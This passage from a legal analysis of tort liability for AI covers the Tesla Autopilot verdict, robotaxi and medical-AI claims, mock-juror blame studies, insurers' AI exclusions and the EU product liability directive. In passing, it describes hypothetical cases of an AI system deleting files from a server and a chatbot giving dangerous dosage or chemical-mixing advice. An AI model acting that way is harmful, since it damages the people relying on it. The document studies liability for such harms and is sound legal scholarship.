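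Business groups argue more broadly in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash and that the features the claimants wanted were not industry custom. Florida law judges a design by the technical knowledge available at the time of manufacture. The brief also points out that a car programmed to brake for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no danger, and the car behind may hit it.

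The point about false braking is a good one, because the risk-utility test has to count the injuries a redesign would cause as well as those it would prevent. The point about industry custom is weaker, because a feature can be feasible before most companies adopt it, and Super Cruise shows that restricting where drivers could use such a system was feasible. Causation is probably the claimants' weakest point, because McGee could have driven down the same road at 62 miles an hour while looking for his phone even if Autopilot had been unavailable.

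None of Bloom's reasoning requires a special rule for AI. Florida law already required manufacturers to anticipate foreseeable carelessness, and a carmaker whose conventional cruise control encouraged drivers to look away could face the same claim. The size of the punitive award might reflect hostility to the technology or, equally, the jurors' view of Tesla's conduct. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at the trial that the company had deleted crash data.

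An appeal ruling would be especially valuable because Tesla has settled other cases. In September 2026 it settled a suit over the death of a Model S driver whose car hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

A California decision shows what can happen when a claimant relies on the wrong test for a design defect. Mallory Harcourt left her new Tesla Model X parked with its doors open and the key inside. Her two-year-old climbed in and drove it into her, injuring her leg and pelvis. According to Axelrad (2026), she sued only under the consumer-expectations test, and in March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the test did not apply. Notice Registry reports the trial judge's reasoning that ordinary consumers could not form minimum safety expectations about such complex, unusual systems in that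 situation. Harcourt lost because she had given up the alternative test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits.

The case was about a car's controls rather than AI, but its reasoning could make the consumer-expectations test least useful for the newest products. People know roughly how brakes should behave, but few have settled expectations about a system they have never used. Claimants who can't rely on such expectations need to hire engineers to describe a safer design, which is expensive. The Tesla claimants could at least point to the company's promises about Autopilot.

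### Cars without one

A driverless taxi has no human driver to share the blame. The company that runs it often designed its driving software too, so an injured person can accuse that company both of bad driving and of selling or using a defective product. Instalaw's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), filed on behalf of Jenifer Hanki against Waymo and its parent company Alphabet, pleads negligence and strict product liability, along with two claims of intentional wrongdoing. If such a case reached a verdict, the jury might compare the car's manoeuvre with what a careful driver would have done and with what better software would have done.

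So far, courts in robotaxi cases have ruled more on where people can sue than on how well the cars must drive. Gino Wilkins worked for the robotaxi company Cruise but was riding as an ordinary customer when he was hurt in one of its cars. A California appeal court sent his claim to private arbitration because the company's app had given him clear notice of its terms, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026). Waymo's terms also require account holders to arbitrate injury claims, according to Advocate's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, an article for claimants' lawyers.

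Robotaxi passengers may be owed more care than other road users, but they are the least likely to establish this in court. In 2025 a San Francisco judge classed Uber as a common carrier, like a train or taxi company, which under California law owes passengers the "utmost care and diligence" (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Will Face Trial in California Rider Sexual Assault Cases*, 2025). That case concerned human drivers, but a robotaxi company also carries the public for money. If courts classed it the same way, it would owe its passengers more than a motorist owes other road users, for a reason unrelated to AI. In arbitration, the same standard could apply, but the decision would usually be private and would not bind anyone else. The first important rulings are therefore more likely to come from cases brought by pedestrians and cyclists, who have not agreed to any terms and would invoke the standard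 of ordinary care.

### A doctor between the system and the patient

Most diagnostic software advises a doctor, who makes the final decision. If a radiologist accepts the software's wrong reading and a tumour goes untreated, the patient's most direct claim is for malpractice. The court compares what the radiologist did with what a competent colleague would have done with the same scan and advice. The software's accuracy matters mainly as evidence of whether the radiologist was reasonable to trust it.

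This standard tends to protect conventional decisions. If software recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, a doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient will have to justify departing from normal practice. A doctor who ignores good advice and gives the normal dose will probably win if sued, even though the patient is just as badly off. The rule could discourage doctors from relying on a system even if it is right more often than they are. Once most doctors follow such advice, those who ignore it will have to justify their decisions instead. Researchers have tested with mock jurors whether people judge doctors this way.

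*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024) finds that traditional ideas of human fault cause serious difficulty when nobody can see how a system reached its answer. A radiologist can compare the software's reading with the image but cannot check its reasoning. If the law expects radiologists to examine every scan as though they had no software, the software will save them little time. If the law lets them rely on it, some patients will be misdiagnosed by a doctor who was not careless. In the numerical example, all 100 injured people might have had careful doctors, in which case none would win a malpractice claim.

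Those patients would have to sue the hospital or the maker. A hospital can be negligent in choosing software, installing it or ignoring reports of errors. The patient could allege that the maker had a feasible safer design or gave inadequate warnings. American courts generally allow makers of drugs and medical devices to warn the doctor instead of the patient, under the learned intermediary rule. A company that tells radiologists its software performs poorly on scans from older machines may have met its duty to warn, even if no patient hears about the problem. Federal approval of a device can also block some claims before a court considers the design.

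The closest court decisions involve surgical robots. According to a University of Richmond law blog, patients have sued surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers, and courts have considered the manufacturer's duty to warn and whether the surgeon's negligence relieved the manufacturer of responsibility.

Tesla made a similar argument about McGee, that the person in charge should have prevented the accident. A patient could reply, as the claimants did, that a busy radiologist may stop looking closely when a system is right 99 times out of 100, so the maker should foresee that nobody will catch the hundredth case. This reply would be harder to win with in medicine, because doctors have professional training and a duty to form their own view, and courts have long treated their judgment as the patient's protection. Evidence that the maker knew its users had stopped checking would make the reply more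 persuasive.

### Harm that passes through the user's own act

A steering error can injure someone directly, but a chatbot's words cause physical harm only if someone acts on them. That person's decision complicates the questions of duty, foreseeability and causation.

Whether harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically the court describes it. A developer could easily have predicted that some users would follow its chatbot's bad medical advice, but not that the chatbot would tell one particular man to stop taking his heart medicine. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues for a general description. Lior finds little difficulty with misuse and ordinary malfunctions, but treats cases in which an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend separately. Nobody may foresee the particular failure in these cases, but developers know that failures of this kind happen and release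 their systems anyway. Lior notes that the jury does not need to find that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable if the harm came from a general risk that a reasonable person would have reduced.

That is a fair account of existing law, but the description of the harm can become too general. If it is enough that an AI system might do something unexpected, every injury is foreseeable and the requirement excludes no claims. Engineers also can't tell from such a description what to fix. "Dangerous dosage advice to patients" is a better description because a company can test for it.

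The legal effect of the user's own act depends on what the user intended. Someone who takes a dangerous dose because a chatbot said it was safe did not choose to be harmed, so the act is merely how the chatbot's error caused the harm. Someone who asks for help with an attack has made a criminal choice, which a court is more likely to treat as the real cause unless the developer had particular reason to expect it. Suicide is harder to classify. Courts have often treated it as the person's own decision, but that is less convincing if the plaintiff alleges that months of conversation with a chatbot helped produce that decision.

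Bloom's order cites *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, for the rule that a claimant who knows a product's risks may be unable to prove causation. An adult who has read many warnings that a chatbot invents medical facts will therefore have a weaker case than a child who thinks of the chatbot as a friend.

The claimant must still show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's mistake. A chatbot company may have a complete transcript, which is more evidence than a court usually gets when someone blames a film or a book. But the transcript can't show what the user would have done if the chatbot had replied differently. The Tesla claimants had the same problem because of McGee's phone, and Bloom let a jury decide the question.

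Under the risk-utility test, a court can compare a chatbot with a better-designed one, so it does not have to decide whether a chatbot is more like a book or a counsellor. But the comparison must include the alternative's realistic drawbacks. A chatbot that ended every conversation mentioning death would fail a widow who wanted to talk about her husband, much as a car fails its driver by braking when nothing is in the way. It might also abandon a suicidal user at the worst moment. A claimant will do better to propose a narrower change, such as transferring the conversation to a person after the user repeatedly expresses suicidal intent.

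### How much opacity matters

Geistfeld observes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars think negligence or a defect will ordinarily be impossible to prove when an AI system's decisions are opaque. They conclude that companies distributing AI commercially should pay for the harm it causes without proof of either. Abraham and Sharkey disagree. They argue that the main tests in tort law are objective, so a court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a design was defective without knowing what went on inside the system, as it already does when it judges human error. They say the same of some claims for defamation and invasion of privacy.

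*Benavides* supports them. The claimants' expert, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, because the systems depended on one another in opaque ways. The case still reached a jury, and jurors did not need to understand the software to consider whether Tesla should have let people use Autopilot on the road where the crash happened.

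But those claimants could point to choices a person had made. Suppose instead that a driverless car mistakes a white lorry for open sky, although the developer tested it well and cannot explain the error. If the court compares the car with a human driver, the claim is easy, because a careful driver would have seen the lorry. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must describe a feasible design that would have recognised the lorry, and usually needs an expert to do so. The system's opacity therefore matters much more under the risk-utility test.

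Some untraceable errors may also be nobody's fault. In the numerical example, the redesigned system still injures 60 people. If no further improvement is worth its cost, they have no claim under the risk-utility test, and neither do people injured by well-designed ladders. Denying both claims treats AI the same as other products, though it may be harsh.

The other 40 injuries raise a problem of proof. Suppose the claimants show, under an objective test, that the product was defective because the developer should have adopted the redesign, but nobody can tell which 40 of the 100 injuries it would have prevented. Each claimant then has a 40% chance of being one of those 40. Claimants usually have to prove that the defect more likely than not caused their own injury, so all 100 could lose even though the developer caused $8 million of avoidable harm.

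Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests looking to medical malpractice, where courts already deal with uncertainty about whether better treatment would have saved a patient. Some American states let a patient recover damages for a lost chance of survival. Under that approach, each of the 100 claimants in the example would receive 40% of $200,000, or $80,000. The developer would pay $8 million in total, which equals the harm it should have prevented. However, courts have mostly confined such claims to medicine, so extending them to AI alone, rather than to every product with the same problem, would create a technology-specific rule.

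This is one of several limited changes that Herbosch prefers to a new liability system. Herbosch thinks AI is mostly like other products, and that the real difficulties come from systems that are very complex or opaque, or that mostly benefit people who do not pay for them. For example, a car that is unusually good at avoiding pedestrians benefits people who never bought one. If its maker has to pay for all the harm its cars cause but cannot charge for all the benefit, it may make too few of them.

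Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so the claimant would not have to prove that a better design was worth its cost. The proposal works well if a contractor mislabelled thousands of images, because the product then differs from what the developer intended. It is less convincing if the developer knowingly bought a small, cheap data set, because the weakness would then result from the developer's plan and appear in every copy of the system. The manufacturing claim in *Benavides* failed for lack of a departure from the intended design. The proposal also would not help a victim if the system failed even though its training data were adequate by any standard.

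Strict liability is harder than negligence to apply to systems that change after sale. In Florida, a claimant relying on strict liability must show that the defect existed when the product was still in the manufacturer's hands. Suppose a company sells a car without defects in 2024 and installs an update in 2026 that makes it brake too late. The owner can still sue for negligence over the update, and Abraham and Sharkey's objective standard applies easily to that claim. To use strict liability, the owner might have to argue that the update was a new product, but it is disputed whether software is a product at all.

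The opposite case may be more common. A company develops safer software in 2026 but never installs it in its 2024 cars. A court that judges the design by what was feasible at manufacture will find no defect, and American courts have been reluctant to require companies to improve products they have already sold. That reluctance made sense when a carmaker had to find thousands of owners and persuade them to visit a garage. It is harder to defend when the company can update every car overnight. If the rule stays the same, it would protect these companies more than its original reason justifies.

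A system that keeps learning from its user presents a further problem, because two copies may behave differently a year after sale. A copy that becomes dangerous resembles the one exploding soda bottle in a good batch, except that it became dangerous only after the customer began using it. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, proposes borrowing from the regime for medical products, in which regulators and courts both have a role and can learn from each other. This suits changing systems better than a single inspection at sale, but most AI products have no regulator comparable to the Food and Drug Administration.

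### A separate system for automated vehicles

Kenneth Abraham had earlier favoured a more radical approach to cars, set out with Robert Rabin in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They propose keeping ordinary tort law until highly automated vehicles make up about a quarter of vehicles on American roads. National legislation would then replace state tort law for injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. Manufacturers would pay into a fund, and injured people would claim from it without proving a defect. According to Ellen Bublick's review in Jotwell, Abraham and Rabin expected accidents to fall steeply and thought manufacturers would then be best placed to prevent the rest.

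The plan avoids nearly all the difficulties with opacity. In the numerical example, the manufacturer would pay $20 million for 100 injuries. A $2 million redesign would cut injuries to 60 and payments to $12 million, so the manufacturer would make the change without a court having to find a defect. It would also compensate all 60 victims. The higher cost might make automated cars too expensive, and Abraham and Rabin suggest subsidies to offset it.

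Bublick is sympathetic to the plan but doubts it has much to do with automation. Scholars had long argued that businesses should bear the cost of accidents their products cause, and that reasoning would apply to many other products. A fund would still have to decide whether an accident arose from an automated vehicle when ice or a badly designed junction contributed.

Ryan Calo's reply, *Commuting to Mars* (2019), objects to the plan's assumptions about the future. Abraham and Rabin leave property damage to owners' insurance, which assumes people will keep owning cars, but Calo expected companies or cities to run fleets instead. Calo points out that federal officials in the 1990s planned for automated cars that would follow equipment built into the road, and that a law written for those cars would be of little use now. Calo also argues that a national system would prevent states from experimenting,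 whereas workers' compensation, its apparent model, varies by state. And if the problem is that juries cannot understand complicated software, Calo sees no clear reason to solve it for cars but not for drones or surgical robots.

Events so far support Calo on ownership, at least for driverless cars. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying them in 15 American cities (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026), and people mostly encounter them as taxis. But fleets also make one part of Abraham and Rabin's plan easier, because the company that designed the software often runs the car and can readily pay. Their plan would take effect only when a quarter of the American fleet, more than 60 million vehicles, was automated. In January 2026, when the federal vehicle-safety agency began investigating a collision between a Waymo car and a child, it estimated that 3,067 vehicles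 used the system concerned (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Ordinary tort law will therefore decide these cases for years, even if Congress eventually supports the plan.

### Equal treatment for people and machines

Abbott's principle is that the law should not favour either people or machines when they do the same task. Abraham and Rabin's fund would break this principle, because manufacturers would pay for every injury while human drivers would pay only for injuries they caused through carelessness.

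Unequal treatment is most likely to discourage the switch to automation, as Abbott fears, when machines are only slightly safer than the people they would replace. If carelessness causes 250 of the 300 human injuries, drivers and their insurers would owe $50 million. A manufacturer that had to pay for every injury would owe only $20 million for a system that injured 100 people, so automation would still be cheaper. But if the system injured 260, the manufacturer would owe $52 million, and the heavier rule could keep people driving even though the machine would prevent 40 injuries.

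Abbott's proposed negligence standard would apply only to machines that are safer than a reasonable person. On the figures above, careful people would have caused only 50 injuries, so the system that causes 100 would not qualify. Even a qualifying system would sometimes make mistakes that no attentive person would make, such as driving into a clearly visible lorry. Its supplier could lose those cases despite an excellent overall record, so comparing AI with a person is not always the more lenient test.

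Treating people and machines alike could also make the law stricter for people. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, finds that familiar negligence rules can deal efficiently with roads shared by human drivers and automated cars, but expects that lawmakers will have to rethink fault for both. Abbott goes further and suggests that once automation is practical and safer, people should be held to the standard of the machine's performance. A driver could then be judged careless simply for taking over from the software, as McGee did when he pressed the accelerator in a car that would otherwise have held its speed to 45 miles an hour.

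## How jurors and insurers treat AI under unchanged rules

Jurors and insurers can treat AI differently from other technologies without a new liability rule. When a driver and a piece of software both contribute to a crash, American jurors usually decide what percentage of the fault belongs to each party, and they can treat AI differently when they set those percentages. Insurers decide whether to cover such losses and what to charge, and they can write different terms for AI into their policies.

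### Blaming the system itself

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mock-juror experiment in which 199 Americans divided fault for harm involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four stories. In the first, a cloned voice makes a fake kidnapping convincing. In the second, a man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI system. In the third, an author's manuscript leaks after an editor gives it to an AI system. In the fourth, an AI system deletes files from a server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

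Participants in the experiment first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned rules for converting fault into payments and answered once more, with a calculator showing what each party would pay or receive.

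Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the system at least once. Participants did so in about 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the lost files, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. The researchers made the company's conduct a cause of the harm only in the manuscript and file stories, so some participants may have used "the AI" partly as a name for the company. Others clearly distinguished the two. One assigned 65% of the fault for deleting the files to the system and none to the company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

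Three participants gave the same first answer about the manuscript: 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, one moved all 15 points to the company. Another raised the remaining shares proportionally, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

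Nguyen and colleagues call the shift of fault from the AI system to victims and users "blame leakage". How often it occurred depends on where the AI's share should have gone. If the company should have absorbed all of it, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If everyone's share should have grown in proportion, fault leaked only when victims and users took on more than their proportional share, which happened in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The second count excludes two answers that had put all the fault on the AI, because they had no other shares to scale up.

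Both benchmarks have some support in existing law. When an employee causes harm at work, courts add the employee's share to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court combined 19% for the employee with 45% for the employer, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for paying the whole award. American courts commonly use proportional scaling to redistribute the share of a defendant who cannot pay. The 73% figure is more useful for comparing an AI system with a human worker, because the employer could not have passed the worker's share on to the victim.

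The experiment did not include a human worker or an ordinary computer program for comparison, so it cannot show that jurors shift blame more readily when AI is involved. It also had participants consider blaming the AI and then removed that option. Real jurors never see a line for the AI system on the verdict form, so they might divide the blame differently from the start.

### What a small shift in fault costs

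Suppose the victim's loss is $100,000. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the victim's recovery by their share of the fault. Under contributory negligence, which a few American states keep, any fault by the victim defeats the claim. A juror who moves one percentage point of fault from the AI to a blameless victim costs that person $1,000 under the first rule and $100,000 under the second. Many states compromise by reducing recovery until the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%, then barring it. With a 50% bar, a victim who is 49% at fault gets $51,000, and one who is 50% at fault gets nothing.

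Applying these rules to the three participants' final answers gives the following awards. Those in the middle columns are calculated assuming comparative negligence, with each defendant owing only its own share.

| Victim / company / user | Both defendants pay | User has no money | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 | $0 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 | $0 |
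| 25% / 30% / 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

When fault shifts from an AI company to an individual user, the victim can lose as much as when it shifts to the victim, because the user often has less money than the company. Joint and several liability prevents this loss by letting the victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, so the company would owe $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 even if the user had nothing. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The rule would be specific to that technology and would not help when fault shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

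Participants rarely changed their answers to escape these rules. After learning about a rule with a cut-off, they crossed it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. None of the four rules had a clear effect on its own, although the combined results moved 3.9 percentage points in victims' favour. One participant lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and called it "a small adjustment". Participants who explained why they crossed a cut-off cited the facts of the case, and none mentioned the money.

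This is reassuring about jurors' honesty, but the test was weak for contributory negligence. Only 14 of the 58 answers in that group put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, low enough that a sympathetic juror might easily reduce it to zero. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's 2012 study of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put most of the fault on a victim in states where doing so would end the claim. That study could not prove that the rule caused the difference, but it suggests that real juries may pay more attention to the consequences.

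### Automated and human drivers

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments comparing how people blame human and machine drivers. In each story, a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. In one of the studies, the machine's average rating for blame and causal responsibility was 76 when it drove alone, but 60 when a human backup also failed to act.

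Participants thought the human and the machine were equally competent, so a low opinion of the software does not explain the gap. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers whose cars share control with a driver. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame supervising drivers even when the drivers could not reasonably have prevented the crash.

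Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, used scenarios without a second driver. In two studies, 198 and 317 people judged the same driving mistakes, made either by a human in an ordinary car or by an automated car. In both studies, people blamed the automated car somewhat more overall. The researchers had expected people to be more sympathetic to machines in novel situations, such as having to cross a line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle, but did not find this.

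Participants thought the automated cars were more likely to make a mistake, so disappointed expectations do not explain the result either. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* offers another possible explanation, which is that people can more easily imagine themselves in the human driver's place.

They may also be reacting to the company behind the car. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors expected more of corporations than of individuals. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing a robotaxi with a taxi company's human driver. If people blamed both companies equally, AI would explain little of the harsher judgement.

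Blame could affect the size of an award as well as who pays it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment in which people thought victims deserved more compensation when automation caused a crash than when a person caused an equally severe one.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Malpractice law's preference for normal practice suggests that a doctor who follows software in giving an unusual dose takes the greater legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In the story, chemotherapy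 harms a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The new American sample gave these average ratings:

| Dose the doctor gave | Software recommended that dose | Software recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The rating rose by 0.42 points when the software supported the dose given, whether standard or unusual, and by 0.29 when the doctor gave the standard dose. When the software recommended an unusual dose, following the advice scored 5.16 and rejecting it scored 5.03. These scores were equivalent under the researchers' statistical test, so a doctor gained nothing by rejecting the advice. German doctors also thought it less reasonable to reject software that recommended standard care. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily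 on medical experts appointed by judges.

Software may therefore give doctors better legal protection than scholars had feared. But none of the doctors in these stories received the same advice from a respected colleague. If a colleague's support would have protected them as much, jurors are treating AI like any other source of medical advice.

The radiology experiments tested how people judge a doctor who misses something the software found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people. In one story, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and 50% when the software had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when the software had found it.

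Some of that increase may be a fair response to the evidence, because the software's finding shows that the bleeding was detectable. A second radiologist who had spotted it would presumably have hurt the defence too. But Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks many people also believe that AI gets everything right. When both the radiologist and the software had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the software wrongly cleared a scan reduced support for the patient from half to a third.

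Jurors' judgments also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the software again found the bleeding and the radiologist again missed it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the software's warning already in view, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read it once before the warning and again afterwards. That is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, although the two experiments had different participants. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, warns that radiologists may agree with the software to protect themselves, leaving patients with unnecessary tests.

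### Why the results differ

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because participants were judging different parties. In the radiology experiment they judged a doctor, and the software's answer was evidence about what the doctor should have seen. Awad and colleagues asked about a machine working with a human, who could take some of the blame. Franklin and colleagues' automated cars had no human partner. Awad and colleagues found equal blame when only one driver made a mistake, and Franklin and colleagues' finding still conflicts with that, but the difference was small.

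If jurors behave like these participants, AI companies will do best at trial when a person was supervising the system and worst when nobody was. A robotaxi company could face a harsher jury than a carmaker whose driver-assistance software made the same mistake. The verdict that put only 33% of the fault on Tesla fits this pattern, but McGee's search for his phone would explain it just as well.

Mock-juror studies are better for learning which facts matter to jurors than for predicting verdicts, because participants read a short description of a case alone and do not hear witnesses, see an injured person or argue with eleven others. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited only people with university degrees. Franklin and colleagues expect discussion and press coverage to increase bias against machines, but a juror who understands software could correct the others. Most malpractice claims settle,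 so jurors' attitudes may matter mainly by influencing what lawyers expect a jury to do.

### Insurers' exclusions

Most American businesses that buy liability insurance have a general policy covering injuries and property damage they cause. The traditional wording does not mention AI, so it may cover harm from an AI system in the same way as harm from a ladder. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026.

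The version of ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) for products and completed work removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The broadest version also removes cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

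A chatbot clearly meets the definition. Software that marks a scan as abnormal might also be creating a "response", and an insurer could argue the same about driving software. Joseph Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told The Insurer (2025) that the exclusions cover only generative AI because businesses have used other AI for decades and customers thought generative AI had unique risks. As of July 2026, courts had issued no leading decision on the wording, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

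The words "arising out of" could reach far beyond AI companies. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does everything else conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later injury, the insurer could refuse to pay, though it would still cover the injury if the same error had been made in an ordinary spreadsheet.

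The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A customer could therefore lose cover if a claimant wrongly alleged that AI was involved.

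Nobody has published a count of how many policies contain these exclusions. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state filing records by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. But the agents' association Big "I" explains in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* that insurers often file wording so they can use it later if they choose. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

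Estimates of how often regulators approve these filings also vary. CSIS cites a news report saying state regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests, while Big "I" gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a refusal rate below 1%. Big "I" may have included many pending filings in its total. Regulators who refused filings objected to broad wording or missing definitions, among other things.

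An AI exclusion in an insurance policy singles out AI, even when the liability rule behind the claim does not. The exclusion may determine whether the injured person gets paid, though it doesn't affect whether the contractor is liable. Without insurance, a small contractor may be no more able to pay than the penniless user in the $100,000 example.

Insurers have also singled out risks other than AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) notes that ISO introduced its AI wording alongside exclusions for assault and human trafficking. Insurers have also filed hundreds of exclusions for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. They appear to be treating AI like other risks that could produce large claims they cannot predict. When ISO limited cyber cover in general policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. But Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors from insurers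 licensed by states to sell standard cover.

### Claims and premiums

There is little claims data to show whether insurers are responding to actual losses. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". If so, companies that use AI have not been paying a surcharge for it that could be compared with the price of covering other technologies.

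The available figures do not measure what insurers charge or pay out for AI risks. Insurance Journal reports that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but this counts cases rather than payments. Most of the cases concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so the rise is weak evidence about the cost of physical injuries. A Geneva Association survey cited by CSIS measured demand, finding that more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover.

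Nobody knows how many insurance policies exclude AI, so the evidence does not yet support CSIS's argument that insurance has become the most important regulator of American AI use. CSIS reasons that many businesses will avoid anything they cannot insure, but some insurers have started to sell the cover that other policies exclude. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and specialist policies offer limits of $25 million to $50 million.

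Businesses that use AI systems built by others are the most exposed. CSIS reports that AI developers typically cap their liability to a business customer at the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. If the shop is liable and its insurance policy excludes generative AI, it may have to pay her whole award itself and recover no more than a year's fees from the developer.

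## The European Union's revised product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces the EU's 1985 strict product liability law. It bars developers from using a contract to limit what they owe people injured by their defective software, though developers may be able to cap what they owe business customers.

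The directive's 24 articles apply to toasters and medicines as well as software, and none mentions AI. AI appears only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and help courts interpret them. According to one recital, new technologies such as AI had made the old law uncertain, and claimants should have the same protection "irrespective of the technology involved".

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the court decides objectively what the public is entitled to expect. A claimant therefore doesn't have to show that ordinary users had already formed expectations about an unfamiliar product, which was the difficulty in Harcourt's case against Tesla. The articles also don't require proof of a better design, and the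 existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

### Software, information and free code

Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small businesses, that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. The directive's new definition covers all movable goods and explicitly includes software, electricity, and the files that control machines such as 3D printers. Software is covered whether it runs on the user's device or is accessed over the internet. The definition therefore covers the code in a car and a chatbot in a browser equally, unlike US law.

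Information, however, is not a product under the directive. If an e-book recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the reader has no claim, but someone whose app miscalculates the dose does. A chatbot that answers a question about doses is harder to classify, because its software is a product but its answer looks like information. The recitals help the claimant somewhat, because they recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot has to run to produce an answer. The company could reply that a sentence on a chat screen is no more a product than a sentence in an e-book. National courts will have to settle this, and they may adopt something close to Judge Conway's distinction between an app's defects and the ideas it expresses.

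The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who share code on a public repository are not liable under it to the code's users. If a company builds that code into something it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the code. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does taking personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses it only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

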